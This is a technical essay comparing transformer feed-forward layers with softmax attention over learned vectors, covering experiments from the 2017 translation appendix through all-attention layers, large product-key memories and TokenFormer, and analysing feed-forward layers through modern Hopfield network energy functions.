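Experiments are needed to determine whether a transformer could use attention over learned vectors in place of its feed-forward layers, because we can't tell from the shared formula alone. Researchers have run several since 2017, first on small translation and language models and later on models with billions of parameters.

### The 2017 translation experiment

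Vaswani and colleagues reported the first test in the appendix to their preprint. Their base model had a width of 512 and 2,048 hidden neurons in each feed-forward layer. They replaced every feed-forward layer with a multi-head attention layer whose keys and values were trainable parameters. Each head had its own keys and values and a query of 64 entries. Otherwise the layer worked like ordinary attention, with softmax and an output projection.

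They trained two versions with different numbers of heads and slots. The scores are for English-to-German translation on a development set.

| Layer | Heads | Slots per head | Perplexity | BLEU | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | – | – | 4.92 | 25.8 | 12 hours |
| Attention over parameters, version 1 | 8 | 1,536 | 4.92 | 25.5 | 16 hours |
| Attention over parameters, version 2 | 16 | 512 | 4.86 | 25.9 | 16 hours |

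The appendix gives 8 heads for version 2 in its text but 16 in its table. Only 16 fits, because version 2 is supposed to have as many parameters as the feed-forward layer, which has 2,097,152. With 16 heads, the query projection, the output projection, the keys and the values have 524,288 parameters each, which adds up to that total. With 8 heads, the total would be half as large.

BLEU isn't very sensitive here. When Vaswani and colleagues halved the number of hidden neurons in the ordinary model, it lost only 0.4 points, not much more than the 0.3 points version 1 lost. Perplexity is more informative, because halving the hidden neurons raised it from 4.92 to 5.12, while neither replacement raised it. The learned slots therefore seem to have made up for the missing feed-forward layers, although the appendix reports only one score for each design. Training took a third longer, even though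 the theoretical computation was the same.

The new layer differs from a feed-forward layer in more than its weight function. Version 1 has 12,288 slots per layer, six times the number of hidden neurons it replaces, but the keys in each head can respond only to the 64 directions that the head's projection keeps. Vaswani and colleagues also multiplied the learned vectors by √512, or about 23, to make them similar in size to activations. This scaling may have been important, because Shen and colleagues later found that a feed-forward layer with plain softmax adds too little to the residual stream.

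### The all-attention layer

In 2019, Sukhbaatar and colleagues merged the learned slots into self-attention itself, so that each block has one layer instead of two. A head in this all-attention layer works as follows:

1. It computes a query from the current token, and a key and a value from every token in its context, as usual.
2. It appends N learned keys and N learned values, the persistent vectors, to these lists.
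3. It computes the score of every key. The scores of context slots include a term for the distance between the two tokens. This term is zero for persistent vectors, which have no position.
4. It applies a single softmax to all the scores and returns the weighted sum of all the values.

The layer then combines its heads as usual. Each head has its own persistent vectors. If N equals the number of hidden neurons in a feed-forward layer, then, ignoring biases, the merged layer has as many parameters as the two layers it replaces, regardless of the number of heads.

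A single softmax covers both the prompt's tokens and the persistent vectors, so they compete for attention weight. In an earlier example, a head at "in" had scores of 2 for "Tower", 1 for "located" and 0 for "The", which gave them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the head also has two persistent vectors with scores of 2 and 0, those vectors get weights of 0.38 and 0.05, and the three tokens' weights fall to 0.38, 0.14 and 0.05, or 57 percent of the total.

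In general, the output of a head is a mixture of two separate lookups:

g · (attention over the context) + (1 − g) · (attention over the persistent vectors)

g = sigmoid(log Σ_context exp(s_j) − log Σ_persistent exp(s_i))

This is the gate of a learned sink, except that a query-dependent quantity replaces the fixed number b. The weight a head takes away from the context also retrieves something, whereas in a learned sink it is lost.

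Merging the attention and feed-forward layers also changes the order of computation. In an ordinary block, the attention layer updates the residual stream before the feed-forward layer receives it. In an all-attention layer, the context slots and persistent slots share the same query, which is computed before the layer updates the residual stream. A persistent slot that responds to the combination of "Eiffel Tower" and "located in" can therefore activate at "in" only if an earlier layer has already moved information about both phrases to that position.

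### Results on characters and words

Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested the design mainly on enwik8 and text8, two collections of Wikipedia text that a model predicts one character at a time. They measured performance in bits per character, the average negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct character. At 0.98 bits, that probability is typically about one-half.

| Dataset | All-attention | Transformer |
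|---|---|---|
| enwik8, small | 1.01 (39 million parameters) | 1.02 (39 million) |
| enwik8, large | 0.98 (114 million) | 0.98 (209 million) |
| text8, small | 1.11 (38 million) | 1.11 (38 million) |
| text8, large | 1.08 (114 million) | 1.07 (209 million) |

On WikiText-103, where the model predicts whole words, an all-attention network with 133 million parameters reached a perplexity of 20.6. The best earlier model of similar size, a Transformer-XL with 151 million parameters, reached 24.0. A larger Transformer-XL, with 257 million parameters, did better than both, at 18.3.

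The WikiText-103 gain is hard to attribute to the persistent vectors, because the all-attention network also used adaptive span, in which each head learns how far back to attend, and the Transformer-XL did not. The comparisons in the table are fairer in this respect, because the transformers there also used adaptive span. But the large models compared there differ in size. Without an ordinary transformer of 114 million parameters, it is impossible to tell how much of the reduction in parameters comes from the persistent vectors and how much from a baseline that was larger than it needed to be.

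In the remaining two comparisons, both between small models, the parameter counts match and the results are practically equal, but the parameters are arranged differently. The small all-attention network has a width of 512, 18 layers, and 1,024 persistent vectors in each of 8 heads. The same number of parameters would make 12 ordinary blocks of that width with 2,048 hidden neurons each. Removing the separate feed-forward layers therefore allows for 18 attention layers instead of 12, and the extra layers may perform some of the computation that the feed-forward layers would have done.

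### Five ways to use the persistent vectors

Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared five variants of the large model on text8 to find out which parts of the design matter. The model has 36 layers, with 8 heads per layer and 2,048 persistent vectors per head.

| Variant | Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All-attn | One softmax over context and persistent slots in every head | Best |
| Attn-split | Separate softmaxes over context slots and persistent slots | Worse than all-attn |
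| Single-head | As attn-split, but with one undivided set of persistent vectors of width 512 | Worse than attn-split |
| Head-split | Half the heads attend only to the context, half only to persistent vectors | Did not work well |
| FF-attn | Ordinary blocks, with softmax replacing ReLU in the feed-forward layers | Worse than all-attn |

The comparison between all-attn and attn-split is the cleanest because only the softmax differs. Attn-split uses two softmaxes, so every head adds a full average of its persistent values, whatever the prompt contains. All-attn uses one, so a head can shift weight between the prompt and the stored vectors, which evidently helped.

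The single-head variant has as many parameters as attn-split, but arranges them as 2,048 wide slots per layer instead of 16,384 narrow ones, and it has one set of weights for the persistent vectors instead of eight. Using several heads may partly compensate for the competition that softmax creates between slots, since each slot competes only with the others in its own head. In the 2017 experiment, the version with more heads also did better, despite having fewer slots.

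The results for the other two variants are harder to interpret. Head-split leaves half of the persistent vectors unused, which removes about 38 million parameters. FF-attn keeps the feed-forward layer as a separate step, so to limit the depth Sukhbaatar and colleagues reduced the number of blocks from 36 to 24 and enlarged each feed-forward layer to 3,072 slots. They say the parameter count is unchanged. If the width stayed at 512, the slots do have 75.5 million parameters either way, but the attention matrices shrink from 37.7 million parameters to 25.2 million.

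FF-attn is the variant closest to simply replacing ReLU with softmax, and it performed worse than the merged layer. Sukhbaatar and colleagues conclude that switching from ReLU to softmax is not sufficient on its own. However, the ablation has no ReLU model of the same size, so it doesn't show whether softmax is worse than ReLU in a separate layer. Shen and colleagues made that comparison on translation four years later and found that plain softmax performed worse than ReLU.

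Sukhbaatar and colleagues also varied the number of persistent vectors. Performance was already good with 1,024 per head. With none, the network is a transformer without feed-forward layers, and it performed poorly. Removing the vectors also removes two-thirds of the parameters, leaving 38 million, so some of the drop in performance must come from the smaller size. Testing an attention-only network with 114 million parameters would have separated the effect of size from the effect of removing the vectors.

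### What a successful replacement shows

These experiments support the claim that, in small models trained from scratch, softmax attention over learned vectors can replace feed-forward layers with little or no decline in average prediction quality. The replacement is a separate layer in the 2017 version and part of self-attention in the 2019 version. Neither version needs an elementwise nonlinearity between two matrices.

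The two experiments provide much less evidence about mechanism. As Geva and colleagues pointed out, the new layers may do the work of feed-forward layers differently. Neither experiment examined which text a persistent vector responds to, or whether its value makes particular words more likely. Even if both had found recognizable topics, this would not have shown that hidden neurons behave the same way.

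An average over all characters or words can also hide differences in factual recall. Most characters in a Wikipedia article can be predicted from spelling, grammar and the preceding text, and few require knowing a fact such as where the Eiffel Tower is. A network could therefore match another's score while being somewhat worse at storing facts and somewhat better at using context. Later experiments on larger memories tested factual questions directly.

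### Memories with a million slots

Some later designs replace a few feed-forward layers with very large memories, in which each token uses only a handful of slots. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles et al., 2019) introduced this method, and *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz et al., 2024) enlarged the memories. Other designs build most of the network from slots. *TokenFormer* (Wang, Fan et al., 2024) replaces every matrix that acts on a token with attention over learned vectors. *Memory Mosaics* (Zhang, Nolte et al., 2024) replaces attention with explicit associative memories, and *Memory Mosaics at scale* (Zhang and Bottou, 2025) reports training a version with about 10 billion parameters.

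The table describes the learned slots in each design, except for the 2024 Memory Mosaics, where it describes the context slots. NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA are sets of factual questions.

| Design | Weight function | Normalization | Slots | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lample and colleagues | Exponential, highest scores only | Softmax over the selected slots | 262,144 per memory in the main tests | Not tested |
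| Berges and colleagues | Exponential, highest scores only | Softmax over the selected slots | 1 million to 64 million | Large gains on both sets |
| Wang and colleagues | GELU | Scores divided by their joint length | 3,072 per feed-forward layer at width 768 | Neither set in the main language comparison |
| Zhang and colleagues | Exponential | Softmax | One per token in each memory | – |
| Zhang and Bottou | SiLU, gated | None | One per hidden neuron | Equal to a transformer |

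Lample and colleagues wanted to add parameters to a model without adding much computation. Each head of their memory layer selects the 32 slots with the highest scores and applies softmax to those scores alone, so every other slot has a weight of zero. Finding the best 32 among 262,144 slots is difficult because comparing the query with every key would take longer than running the rest of the model.

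They solved this by building each key from two halves. The layer stores two lists, each containing 512 half-keys of 256 entries. Pairing every half-key in one list with every one in the other gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 full keys, which the layer doesn't need to construct explicitly. If we split the query the same way, the score of a full key is the sum of the scores of its halves.

The search takes the 32 best half-keys from each list and then the 32 best of their 1,024 pairings. This finds the same slots as an exhaustive search. A half-key outside the top 32 in its list can be ignored because 32 others would score at least as well with the same partner. Each head computes 1,024 dot products of length 256 instead of 262,144 of length 512.

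The layer has four such heads and adds their results. Each head has its own queries and half-keys, but all four share one set of values. *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024), which builds on this design, writes product-key memory in the same form as attention and feed-forward layers.

On a corpus of 28 billion words of news, a transformer with 12 blocks and a width of 1,024 had a perplexity of 17.7. Replacing one of its feed-forward layers with a memory lowered the perplexity to 15.6. The model with the memory also ran almost twice as fast as an ordinary transformer with 24 blocks, which had a perplexity of 16.0. The two 12-block models are similar in speed but differ greatly in size, since the memory's values alone have 268 million parameters, while the 12 original blocks have about 150 million.

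In a smaller model with six blocks, a memory with about 16,000 slots only matched the feed-forward layer it replaced, at a perplexity of 23. With a million slots, perplexity fell to 18.0. A memory that selects a few slots by softmax therefore needed far more slots than a feed-forward layer has neurons, which is practical only because the unselected slots require almost no computation.

Many slots also went unused at first. Training changes only the values that a query selects, so a slot that no query selects can't improve. In the largest memory, queries from the test text selected only 26 percent of the slots. Batch normalization, which rescales each entry of the query using its mean and variance over many tokens, raised this share to 80 percent and lowered perplexity from 19.8 to 18.0. Shen and colleagues later suspected a similar problem in their softmax feed-forward layers, where a few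 slots held most of the weight.

### Memory layers and factual questions

Berges and colleagues kept the product keys and the softmax over selected slots. Their improved version, Memory+, replaces three feed-forward layers with memory layers that share one set of slots. It also multiplies each entry of the memory's output by a SiLU gate computed from the layer's input. The gate can shrink the output, which would always be a full weighted average with softmax alone.

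The models had 1.3 billion parameters before any memory was added and were trained on a trillion tokens. The NaturalQuestions figures are the percentage of exact answers. The TriviaQA figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words. PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, is included for comparison.

| Model | Total parameters | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
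| Ordinary transformer | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 | 72.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 | 73.7 |
| PEER | 3.6 billion | 12.3 | 42.5 | 73.3 |
| Memory+, 1 million slots | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 | 75.4 |
| Memory+, 64 million slots | 139 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 | 77.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 | 78.4 |

With 64 million slots, the small model came close to Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, although Llama 2 was trained with ten times as much computation. Scores on factual questions rose much more than the PIQA score. This is direct evidence that learned slots can hold facts, at least when there are many of them.

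It's less clear that the gains depend on the attention-like lookup. A mixture of experts replaces each feed-forward layer with several and uses only some of them for each token, so it too adds parameters without adding much computation. Memory+ did far better than a mixture of experts of about the same size. But that mixture of experts scored below the ordinary transformer on TriviaQA despite having almost three times as many parameters, which suggests it was a weak baseline. Berges and colleagues trained it with one method of assigning tokens to experts and evaluated it with another.

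PEER also searches a large set of keys, but each selected item is a pair of vectors that works like a hidden neuron, so the layer assembles a small feed-forward network for each token. On TriviaQA, it came close to Memory+ and beat the 39.5 scored by the plain memory layer without the gate. Choosing a few items from a very large set may therefore matter more than whether those items are stored values or small pieces of a feed-forward layer.

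The gains were smaller at a larger scale. Berges and colleagues added 16 million memory slots, or 64 billion parameters, to an 8-billion-parameter model and trained it on a trillion tokens. The added memory raised the score on NaturalQuestions from 25.2 to 27.1 and the score on TriviaQA from 63.6 to 68.2, but slightly lowered one of two coding scores. The advantage on TriviaQA had been larger after 200 billion tokens, and Berges and colleagues suggest that memory helps a model learn facts faster.

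Berges and colleagues also found a limit to how many feed-forward layers a memory can replace. The table gives the average loss per token and the loss on the correct answers to TriviaQA questions.

| Feed-forward layers replaced | Loss | TriviaQA loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.11 | 8.34 |
| Three, in the best placement | 2.06 | 7.20 |
| Six | 2.11 | 7.73 |

Going from three to six memory layers raised the loss on both factual answers and general text. Six layers still had a lower loss than one on factual answers, and the same loss on general text. Berges and colleagues conclude that the model needs both memory layers and feed-forward layers. This fits the view that feed-forward layers do more than recall facts, but it doesn't contradict the 2019 result. The all-attention network used every slot for every token and kept roughly the same amount of computation as the layers it replaced. In a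 memory layer, each token uses only a few slots, so each further replacement reduces computation. It also adds no storage, because the memory layers share their slots.

The selected slots still depend on the context, unlike the feed-forward outputs in MemoryLLM. Sparse selection also lets a model learn new facts through updates to a few slots, which Berges and colleagues hoped would reduce forgetting.

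### TokenFormer

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to enlarge a trained model without retraining it from scratch. They replaced the feed-forward layer with a single layer of attention over learned vectors, and did the same for the query, key, value and output projections of self-attention. Attention between tokens still uses softmax. At the dimensions of GPT-2 small, each projection has 768 learned slots and each feed-forward replacement has 3,072, the same number as in GPT-2's feed-forward layer.

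For the learned slots, they divide the scores by the square root of the sum of their squares and then apply GELU. They report that this trained more stably and performed better than softmax. Ignoring any constant scale, the division turns the three-slot layer's scores (2, 1, −0.5) into (0.87, 0.44, −0.22), and GELU then gives weights of 0.71, 0.29 and −0.09. Each slot's score affects the other slots' weights through the division, as with softmax, but the weights can be negative and need not add to one. When no key matches, as with the scores (−2, −4, −1), the output has a length of only about 0.09, compared with 0.81 for softmax.

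Without the division, this would be an ordinary GELU layer without biases. The part that replaces the feed-forward layer is therefore closer to a feed-forward layer than to softmax attention, although *TokenFormer* describes its design as fully attention-based. The model's performance is weak evidence that softmax attention could replace feed-forward layers.

The weight function also explains how the model can grow. Wang and colleagues add slots with zero keys and random values. A zero key gives a score of zero, which adds nothing to the sum of squares and which GELU turns into a weight of zero, so the new slots contribute nothing until training changes their keys. With softmax, a score of zero has an exponential of 1, so every new slot would immediately reduce the weights of the old ones.

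TokenFormer enlarged a model from 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters in three steps by adding slots with zero keys. It reports performance similar to that of transformers trained from scratch, with less than half the training compute. Ordinary feed-forward layers could grow the same way, since a slot with a zero key and no bias adds nothing to their output either. TokenFormer also applies the method to the attention projections, which are ordinarily matrices without slots.

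### Memory Mosaics

Zhang and colleagues derived their memories from kernel regression, a statistical method that estimates the value at a point by averaging known values nearby. A slot's weight is exp(−β|q − k_i|²), divided by the sum of these terms over all slots, so it depends on the distance between the query and the key. The squared distance expands to

|q − k_i|² = |q|² − 2 q·k_i + |k_i|²

If all the keys have the same length, the first and last terms are the same for every slot and cancel in the division, leaving the softmax attention weights. In this reading, an attention head estimates the average value paired with similar keys so far in the text.

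The memories start empty for each text. Each key summarizes recent tokens, and its value includes information about the token that came next, so the model can store the pair only after that token appears. When a similar key occurs again, the memory returns information about the token that followed last time. A single layer can therefore continue a repeated pattern, whereas an ordinary transformer needs at least two attention layers to do so.

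Zhang and Bottou gave the larger model separate memories for recent and distant tokens. They let β rise with the number of stored pairs, because a memory with more examples to average can rely on closer matches. For knowledge that persists between texts, they used an ordinary feed-forward layer with SwiGLU. They cite the 2019 all-attention paper for the view that such a layer and a key-value memory are interchangeable, and chose the feed-forward layer because it is more efficient to compute.

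After training on a trillion tokens, Zhang and Bottou's model scored 30.9 on NaturalQuestions and 62.0 on TriviaQA, compared with 31.9 and 61.5 for a transformer trained with the same configuration. They expected similar scores because both models store persistent knowledge in the same kind of layer. These results don't show whether learned slots with softmax would work as well at this scale.

They also removed the memory for distant tokens from the trained model. Scores on NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA changed by only 0.1 points, which is consistent with the answers coming mostly from the weights. The context memories helped on questions about documents in the prompt. With 32,000 tokens of unrelated documents, the model scored 53.4 percent and the transformer 41.1 percent.

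## The modern Hopfield network reading

A Hopfield network repeats its lookup, using each result as the next query, until the result stops changing. An attention head or a feed-forward layer performs its lookup only once. John Hopfield proposed the original version of the network in 1982 as a model of associative memory, which recovers a whole memory from a partial or damaged copy. Theorems establish how many patterns Hopfield networks can store and how reliably they retrieve them, so it would be useful if transformer layers were Hopfield networks. Attention comes close to being one, but a feed-forward layer qualifies only under conditions that ordinary training doesn't impose.

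### Moving downhill to a stored pattern

*Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) compares a Hopfield network's state to a ball rolling downhill. The height of the landscape is the energy, a single number that depends on the state, and the stored patterns should lie at the low points. Energy differs from training loss because training lowers the loss by changing the weights, while a Hopfield network keeps its weights fixed and lowers the energy by changing its state.

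In the original network, the state σ and the stored patterns k_i are lists of N entries, each 1 or −1. The energy is

E(σ) = −½ Σ_i (k_i·σ)²

and the network flips an entry of the state whenever that lowers the energy. Suppose the only stored pattern is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the state is (1, 1, 1, −1). Their dot product is 2, so the energy is −2. Flipping the last entry lowers it to −8, while flipping any other entry raises it to 0. The network therefore repairs the last entry and stops.

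When the network stores too many patterns, neighbouring low points merge into states that match none of them. The limit is about 0.14N random patterns if a few errors are acceptable. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, raised it by replacing the square with a steeper function:

E(σ) = −Σ_i F(k_i·σ)

With F(z) = zⁿ, they estimate that a large network can store about N^(n−1) / (2(2n−3)!! ln N) random patterns without errors, where (2n−3)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2n−3. The table gives this estimate for N = 768, the width of GPT-2 small.

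| Power n in the energy | Patterns stored without errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 58 |
| 3 | 14,800 |
| 4 | 2.3 million |

The counts are approximate. Simulations in the review *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) gave noisy results for small networks and suggested that the formula is conservative there. The review describes only the change in the power of N as robust. With an exponential F, the limit grows as 2^(N/2).

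### The log-sum-exp energy

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the exponential version to states and patterns with continuous entries. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the stored patterns k_1 to k_N, and let ξ be the state. Leaving out two constants, their energy is

E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σ_i exp(β k_i·ξ) + ½|ξ|²

For large β, the logarithm divided by β is close to the highest score, so the first term is low when the state matches some pattern well. The second term keeps the state from growing without limit.

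The gradient of the first term is −Xp, where p = softmax(βXᵀξ) contains the softmax weights of the patterns. The gradient of the second term is ξ. A downhill step of size one therefore gives ξ − (ξ − Xp) = Xp, or

ξ_new = X softmax(βXᵀξ)

This step never raises the energy, although a step that large could normally overshoot and do so. The first term of the energy is concave, so it never rises above its tangent at the current state. Replacing the term with that tangent gives a bowl-shaped function that equals the energy at the current state and is at least as large everywhere else. Its lowest point is Xp, so the energy at Xp can't exceed the energy at the current state.

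With β = 1/8, this update is the softmax attention of a GPT-2 head in which each key is also its own value. Suppose the stored patterns are the keys of the three-slot layer, (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 1). With β = 1, repeated updates move the state (1, 0.5) to (1.32, 0.56), then to (1.57, 0.38), until it settles at about (1.95, 0.05), close to the stored pattern (2, 0). With β = 4, the first update from the same state reaches (1.96, 0.04).

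Ramsauer and colleagues distinguish three kinds of fixed point, and the same three patterns produce all of them.

| Fixed point | β | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all patterns | 0.1 | Anywhere | (0.31, 1.05) |
| Average of a group of similar patterns | 1 | (−1, 1) | (−0.12, 1.81) |
| Close to a single pattern | 1 | (1, 0.5) | (1.95, 0.05) |

The average of a group is called a metastable state. Here it is 83 percent (0, 2) and 15 percent (−1, 1). The network can't retrieve (−1, 1) alone at any β, because (−1, 1) has a dot product of 2 with both (0, 2) and itself.

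Ramsauer and colleagues define a stored pattern's separation as its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. They prove that the retrieval error shrinks exponentially as the separation grows, so one update is usually enough when the pattern is well separated and the query is close to it.

"Hopfield Networks is All You Need" proves a capacity theorem for random patterns of equal length. With probability 1 − p, the network can store at least √p · c^((d−1)/4) of them, where d is the dimension and c depends on β, d, p and the length of the patterns. In one example, with d = 75, β = 1 and p = 0.001, c is about 1.37, so the theorem guarantees only about 11 patterns. With d = 768 and otherwise the same settings, it guarantees about 10²³.

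### From Hopfield networks to transformer layers

This update becomes ordinary attention if the network takes one step instead of many and a value projection transforms the result. In Ramsauer and colleagues' first formula, the values are a linear function of the keys. A transformer instead computes the values directly from the tokens, so a value can include information that the 64-entry key lacks.

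Ramsauer and colleagues also examined trained BERT models, which are bidirectional text encoders. For each head, they counted how many tokens it took to make up 90 percent of the attention weight. Heads in the early layers mostly averaged over very many tokens, and those in the last layers over a medium number, which the paper describes as operating in metastable states. However, the count measures how widely a head spreads its weight in a single step, not where repeated updates would settle.

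HopfieldLayer, one of the layers Ramsauer and colleagues propose, uses the same stored patterns for every input, either training examples or a learned matrix. With a learned matrix, the layer is softmax attention over persistent vectors, and they suggest it as a substitute for a fully connected layer. In their drug-design experiments, the stored patterns were training molecules and their labels were the values. This method set a new best result on two of four datasets. On 75 small classification datasets, their Hopfield network had the best average rank, but its lead over the next three methods was not statistically significant. None of these experiments tested the layer as a replacement for the feed-forward layers of a language model.

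### An energy whose downhill step is a feed-forward layer

For an elementwise weight function f, choose a function G whose derivative is f and define

E(x) = −Σ_i G(k_i·x)

By the chain rule, the gradient is −Σ_i f(k_i·x) k_i. A downhill step of size one is therefore

x ← x + Σ_i f(k_i·x) k_i

This is a feed-forward layer with its residual connection, except that every value equals its key, so the weights are tied. Multiplying a slot's energy term by a constant multiplies its value by the same constant, so the value can be any multiple of the key. The input bias goes inside G, and the output bias adds the term −b2·x to the energy.

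For ReLU, G(z) is ½z² when z is positive and zero otherwise. Krotov and Hopfield showed in 2016 that, in general, the power in the activation function is one lower than the power in the energy. ReLU therefore corresponds to n = 2, which has the smallest capacity in the table above.

Having an energy function isn't enough to make a layer work as a memory. If we set the values of the three-slot layer equal to its keys, the query (1, 0.5) produces the output (4, 2), and adding this to the query gives (5, 2.5). Every later step multiplies the state by five again. The energy falls at each step, from −2.5 to −62.5 at the first one, but the state never settles because the energy has no lowest point.

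*Energy Transformer* (2023) prevents this with layer normalization. The energy depends on the normalized vector, whose length stays bounded, while each step changes the unnormalized one. Krotov and colleagues prove that the energy can't rise under these updates when they are continuous. The block's energy is the sum of two terms, one for attention between tokens and one for a Hopfield network with learned patterns. The block reduces this sum over many steps with the same weights, for example to fill in the hidden parts of an image.

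The 2023 paper concludes that the entire transformer block can be viewed as a single large Hopfield network. This is true of the block it introduces, but unlike an ordinary block, that one runs its attention and feed-forward parts in parallel, has no separate value matrix, and ties its feed-forward weights. The paper tested the design on image completion and graphs and left language for future work.

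*Dense Associative Memories with Analog Circuits* (2025) describes a language version that uses a single energy function for both fixed slots and context slots. The attention part uses softmax and gains a hidden neuron with each new token, while the Hopfield part uses ReLU and keeps the same learned neurons.

### The symmetry test

An ordinary layer has separate keys and values, so does it have some other energy? A standard test from calculus gives the answer. If FF(x) is the downhill direction of an energy, its matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, must be symmetric at every x, because the order in which we take second derivatives doesn't matter. For a feed-forward layer, the Jacobian is

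J(x) = Σ_i f′(k_i·x + b_i) v_i k_iᵀ

The original three-slot layer fails this test. Its first two values are half their keys, so those slots contribute symmetric matrices. But the third slot has the key (−1, 1) and the value (−1, −1), which are perpendicular. Near x = (−1, 1), the second and third slots are active, and the layer computes

FF(x) = (x_1 − x_2, x_1 + x_2)

The derivative of the first output with respect to x_2 is −1, while that of the second output with respect to x_1 is 1, so the layer has no energy function. If it had one, going once counterclockwise around a circle with an area of 1 would lower the energy by 2, but the energy can't change over a path that ends where it began.

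With ReLU, the test applies to each slot separately. When x crosses a boundary where only slot i switches on, the Jacobian changes by v_i k_iᵀ. If the Jacobian is symmetric on both sides, v_i k_iᵀ must be symmetric, which requires v_i to be a multiple of k_i. Slots that always switch together need not meet this condition individually, because the asymmetric parts of their terms can cancel. GELU has no sharp boundary, but the conclusion is the same if the slopes of the slots vary independently.

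A slot with a negative multiple passes the test, but its energy term is a hill instead of a valley, so it pushes the state away from its key.

This requirement is built into the theory of modern Hopfield networks. In *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning*, Krotov and Hopfield (2020) derived them from a network with two groups of neurons, in which each hidden neuron corresponds to a slot. *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025) points out that models of this type use the same memory matrix in both directions.

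Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, use separate matrices and note that this breaks the assumption behind the guarantee that energy falls. Their design, which carries a running average of the attention scores from layer to layer, still lowered the perplexity of GPT-2 small on WikiText-103 from 22.9 to 20.7. Hopfield theory can therefore lead to good architectures even where its guarantees don't apply.

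### Recalling Paris

Tied weights are a problem for factual recall because the answer usually isn't part of the question. In the earlier example, a slot with the key s + r and a bias of −1.5 responded to the Eiffel Tower, s, together with the relation "located in", r. If its value is also s + r, the slot only strengthens the subject and relation already in the input.

A tied slot can recall Paris if its pattern includes the answer. Let p be a unit vector for Paris, perpendicular to s and r, and let the key and value both be s + r + p. For the query s + r, the score is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the slot adds 0.5(s + r + p), which includes Paris. But the query r + p has the same score. The slot would therefore recall the Eiffel Tower from "Paris is located in" as strongly as it recalls Paris from "The Eiffel Tower is located in", unless the model represents Paris differently as a subject and as an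 answer.

In 2016, Krotov and Hopfield classified handwritten digits by treating the 784 pixels of an image and 10 label neurons as one pattern. The network kept the pixels fixed and updated only the labels, once. With 2,000 memories and n = 2, which corresponds to ReLU, the error was around 1.6 percent, similar to the best published results for comparable networks. All their runs with n = 3 had lower error.

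The same idea gives an energy for any feed-forward layer, even one with untied weights. Introduce a separate output vector y and define

E(x, y) = −Σ_i G(k_i·x + v_i·y)

Each slot now stores its key and value concatenated as a single pattern. With x fixed and y starting at 0, one gradient descent step on the energy in y is Σ_i f(k_i·x) v_i, which equals the output of the layer without biases.

This construction answers the symmetry objection, but like the sum over slots, it works even for random weights, so it doesn't show what training has produced. It also describes only the first step. A second step would use the scores k_i·x + v_i·y, with x still fixed, which an ordinary transformer never computes. Instead, the transformer adds the output to the residual stream, so input and output end up in the same vector.

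The slot weights are the same as in a network with tied keys and values, so one could reply, by analogy with the value projection in attention, that the keys select a memory by the Hopfield rule and the values only translate it into an output. But the output is not the next state of the tied network, so theorems about where that state will settle don't apply to it.

If a single matrix P maps every key to its value, so that v_i = P k_i for every slot, and P turns every vector by less than 90 degrees, small steps still lower the energy. In GPT-2 small, P would have about 590,000 entries, while W2 has 2.36 million, so most choices of W2 don't satisfy this condition.

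### One step and 3,072 slots

According to Krotov and colleagues, an associative memory can take as many steps as a question requires, and its answer stays the same once it has settled. In an ordinary transformer, each feed-forward layer takes one step with its own weights, and then the next attention layer changes the state. Even if each of the 12 feed-forward layers in GPT-2 small had an energy function, the model would take only one step on each of 12 different energy landscapes.

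Ramsauer and colleagues proved that one step can be enough when the stored patterns are well separated, but their proof depends on softmax. In the tied ReLU example, one step moved the state from (1, 0.5) to (5, 2.5), farther from every stored pattern than the starting point. Normalization and negative biases might help, but the softmax theorem doesn't show that they make one step sufficient.

The capacity theorem doesn't carry over either. Even with softmax, its exponential capacity is the number of patterns that can coexist before the network confuses them. Each pattern needs its own column in X, so a network with 3,072 columns stores 3,072 patterns. The theorem implies that 768 dimensions have ample room for those patterns, but it doesn't let the network compress exponentially many facts into them.

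For ReLU, the formula for n = 2 gives 58 random patterns in 768 dimensions, far fewer than the layer's 3,072 slots. That figure assumes no thresholds, so it isn't a limit for GPT-2, but it does suggest that the slots of a ReLU layer need not be separate memories. In Krotov and Hopfield's digit classifiers, the learned patterns for n = 2 and n = 3 didn't look like digits, and many of them contributed to each answer. With much higher powers, individual patterns became prototypes of whole digits. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* describes this shift as a change in the algorithm as well as in the capacity. Within Hopfield theory, ReLU therefore belongs at the low-power end of the range, where slots act together as features.

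### Causal energy minimization

In *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026) built the missing condition into a language model's attention and gated feed-forward layers and measured the effect. They treat each layer as one or more downhill steps on an energy function that depends on the tokens so far.

For attention, the energy is a log-sum-exp term for each head, without the ½|ξ|² term. A downhill step therefore adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. The derivation requires the key projection to equal the value projection and the query projection to equal the output projection, which halves the number of parameters.

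For a gated layer, with slot weights f(k_i·x)(u_i·x), Xu and colleagues fix the second factor at its value for the layer's input h:

E(x | h) = −Σ_i (u_i·h) G(k_i·x)

One step from x = h adds Σ_i (u_i·h) f(k_i·h) k_i. This is a gated layer with v_i = k_i, which has two-thirds of the usual parameters because two of its three matrices are the same. The gate has to be fixed because if u_i·x varied with x, the gradient would contain another term that an ordinary gated layer doesn't have.

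The landscape therefore changes with every input. The factor u_i·h can also be negative, so the same slot may be a valley for one token and a hill for another.

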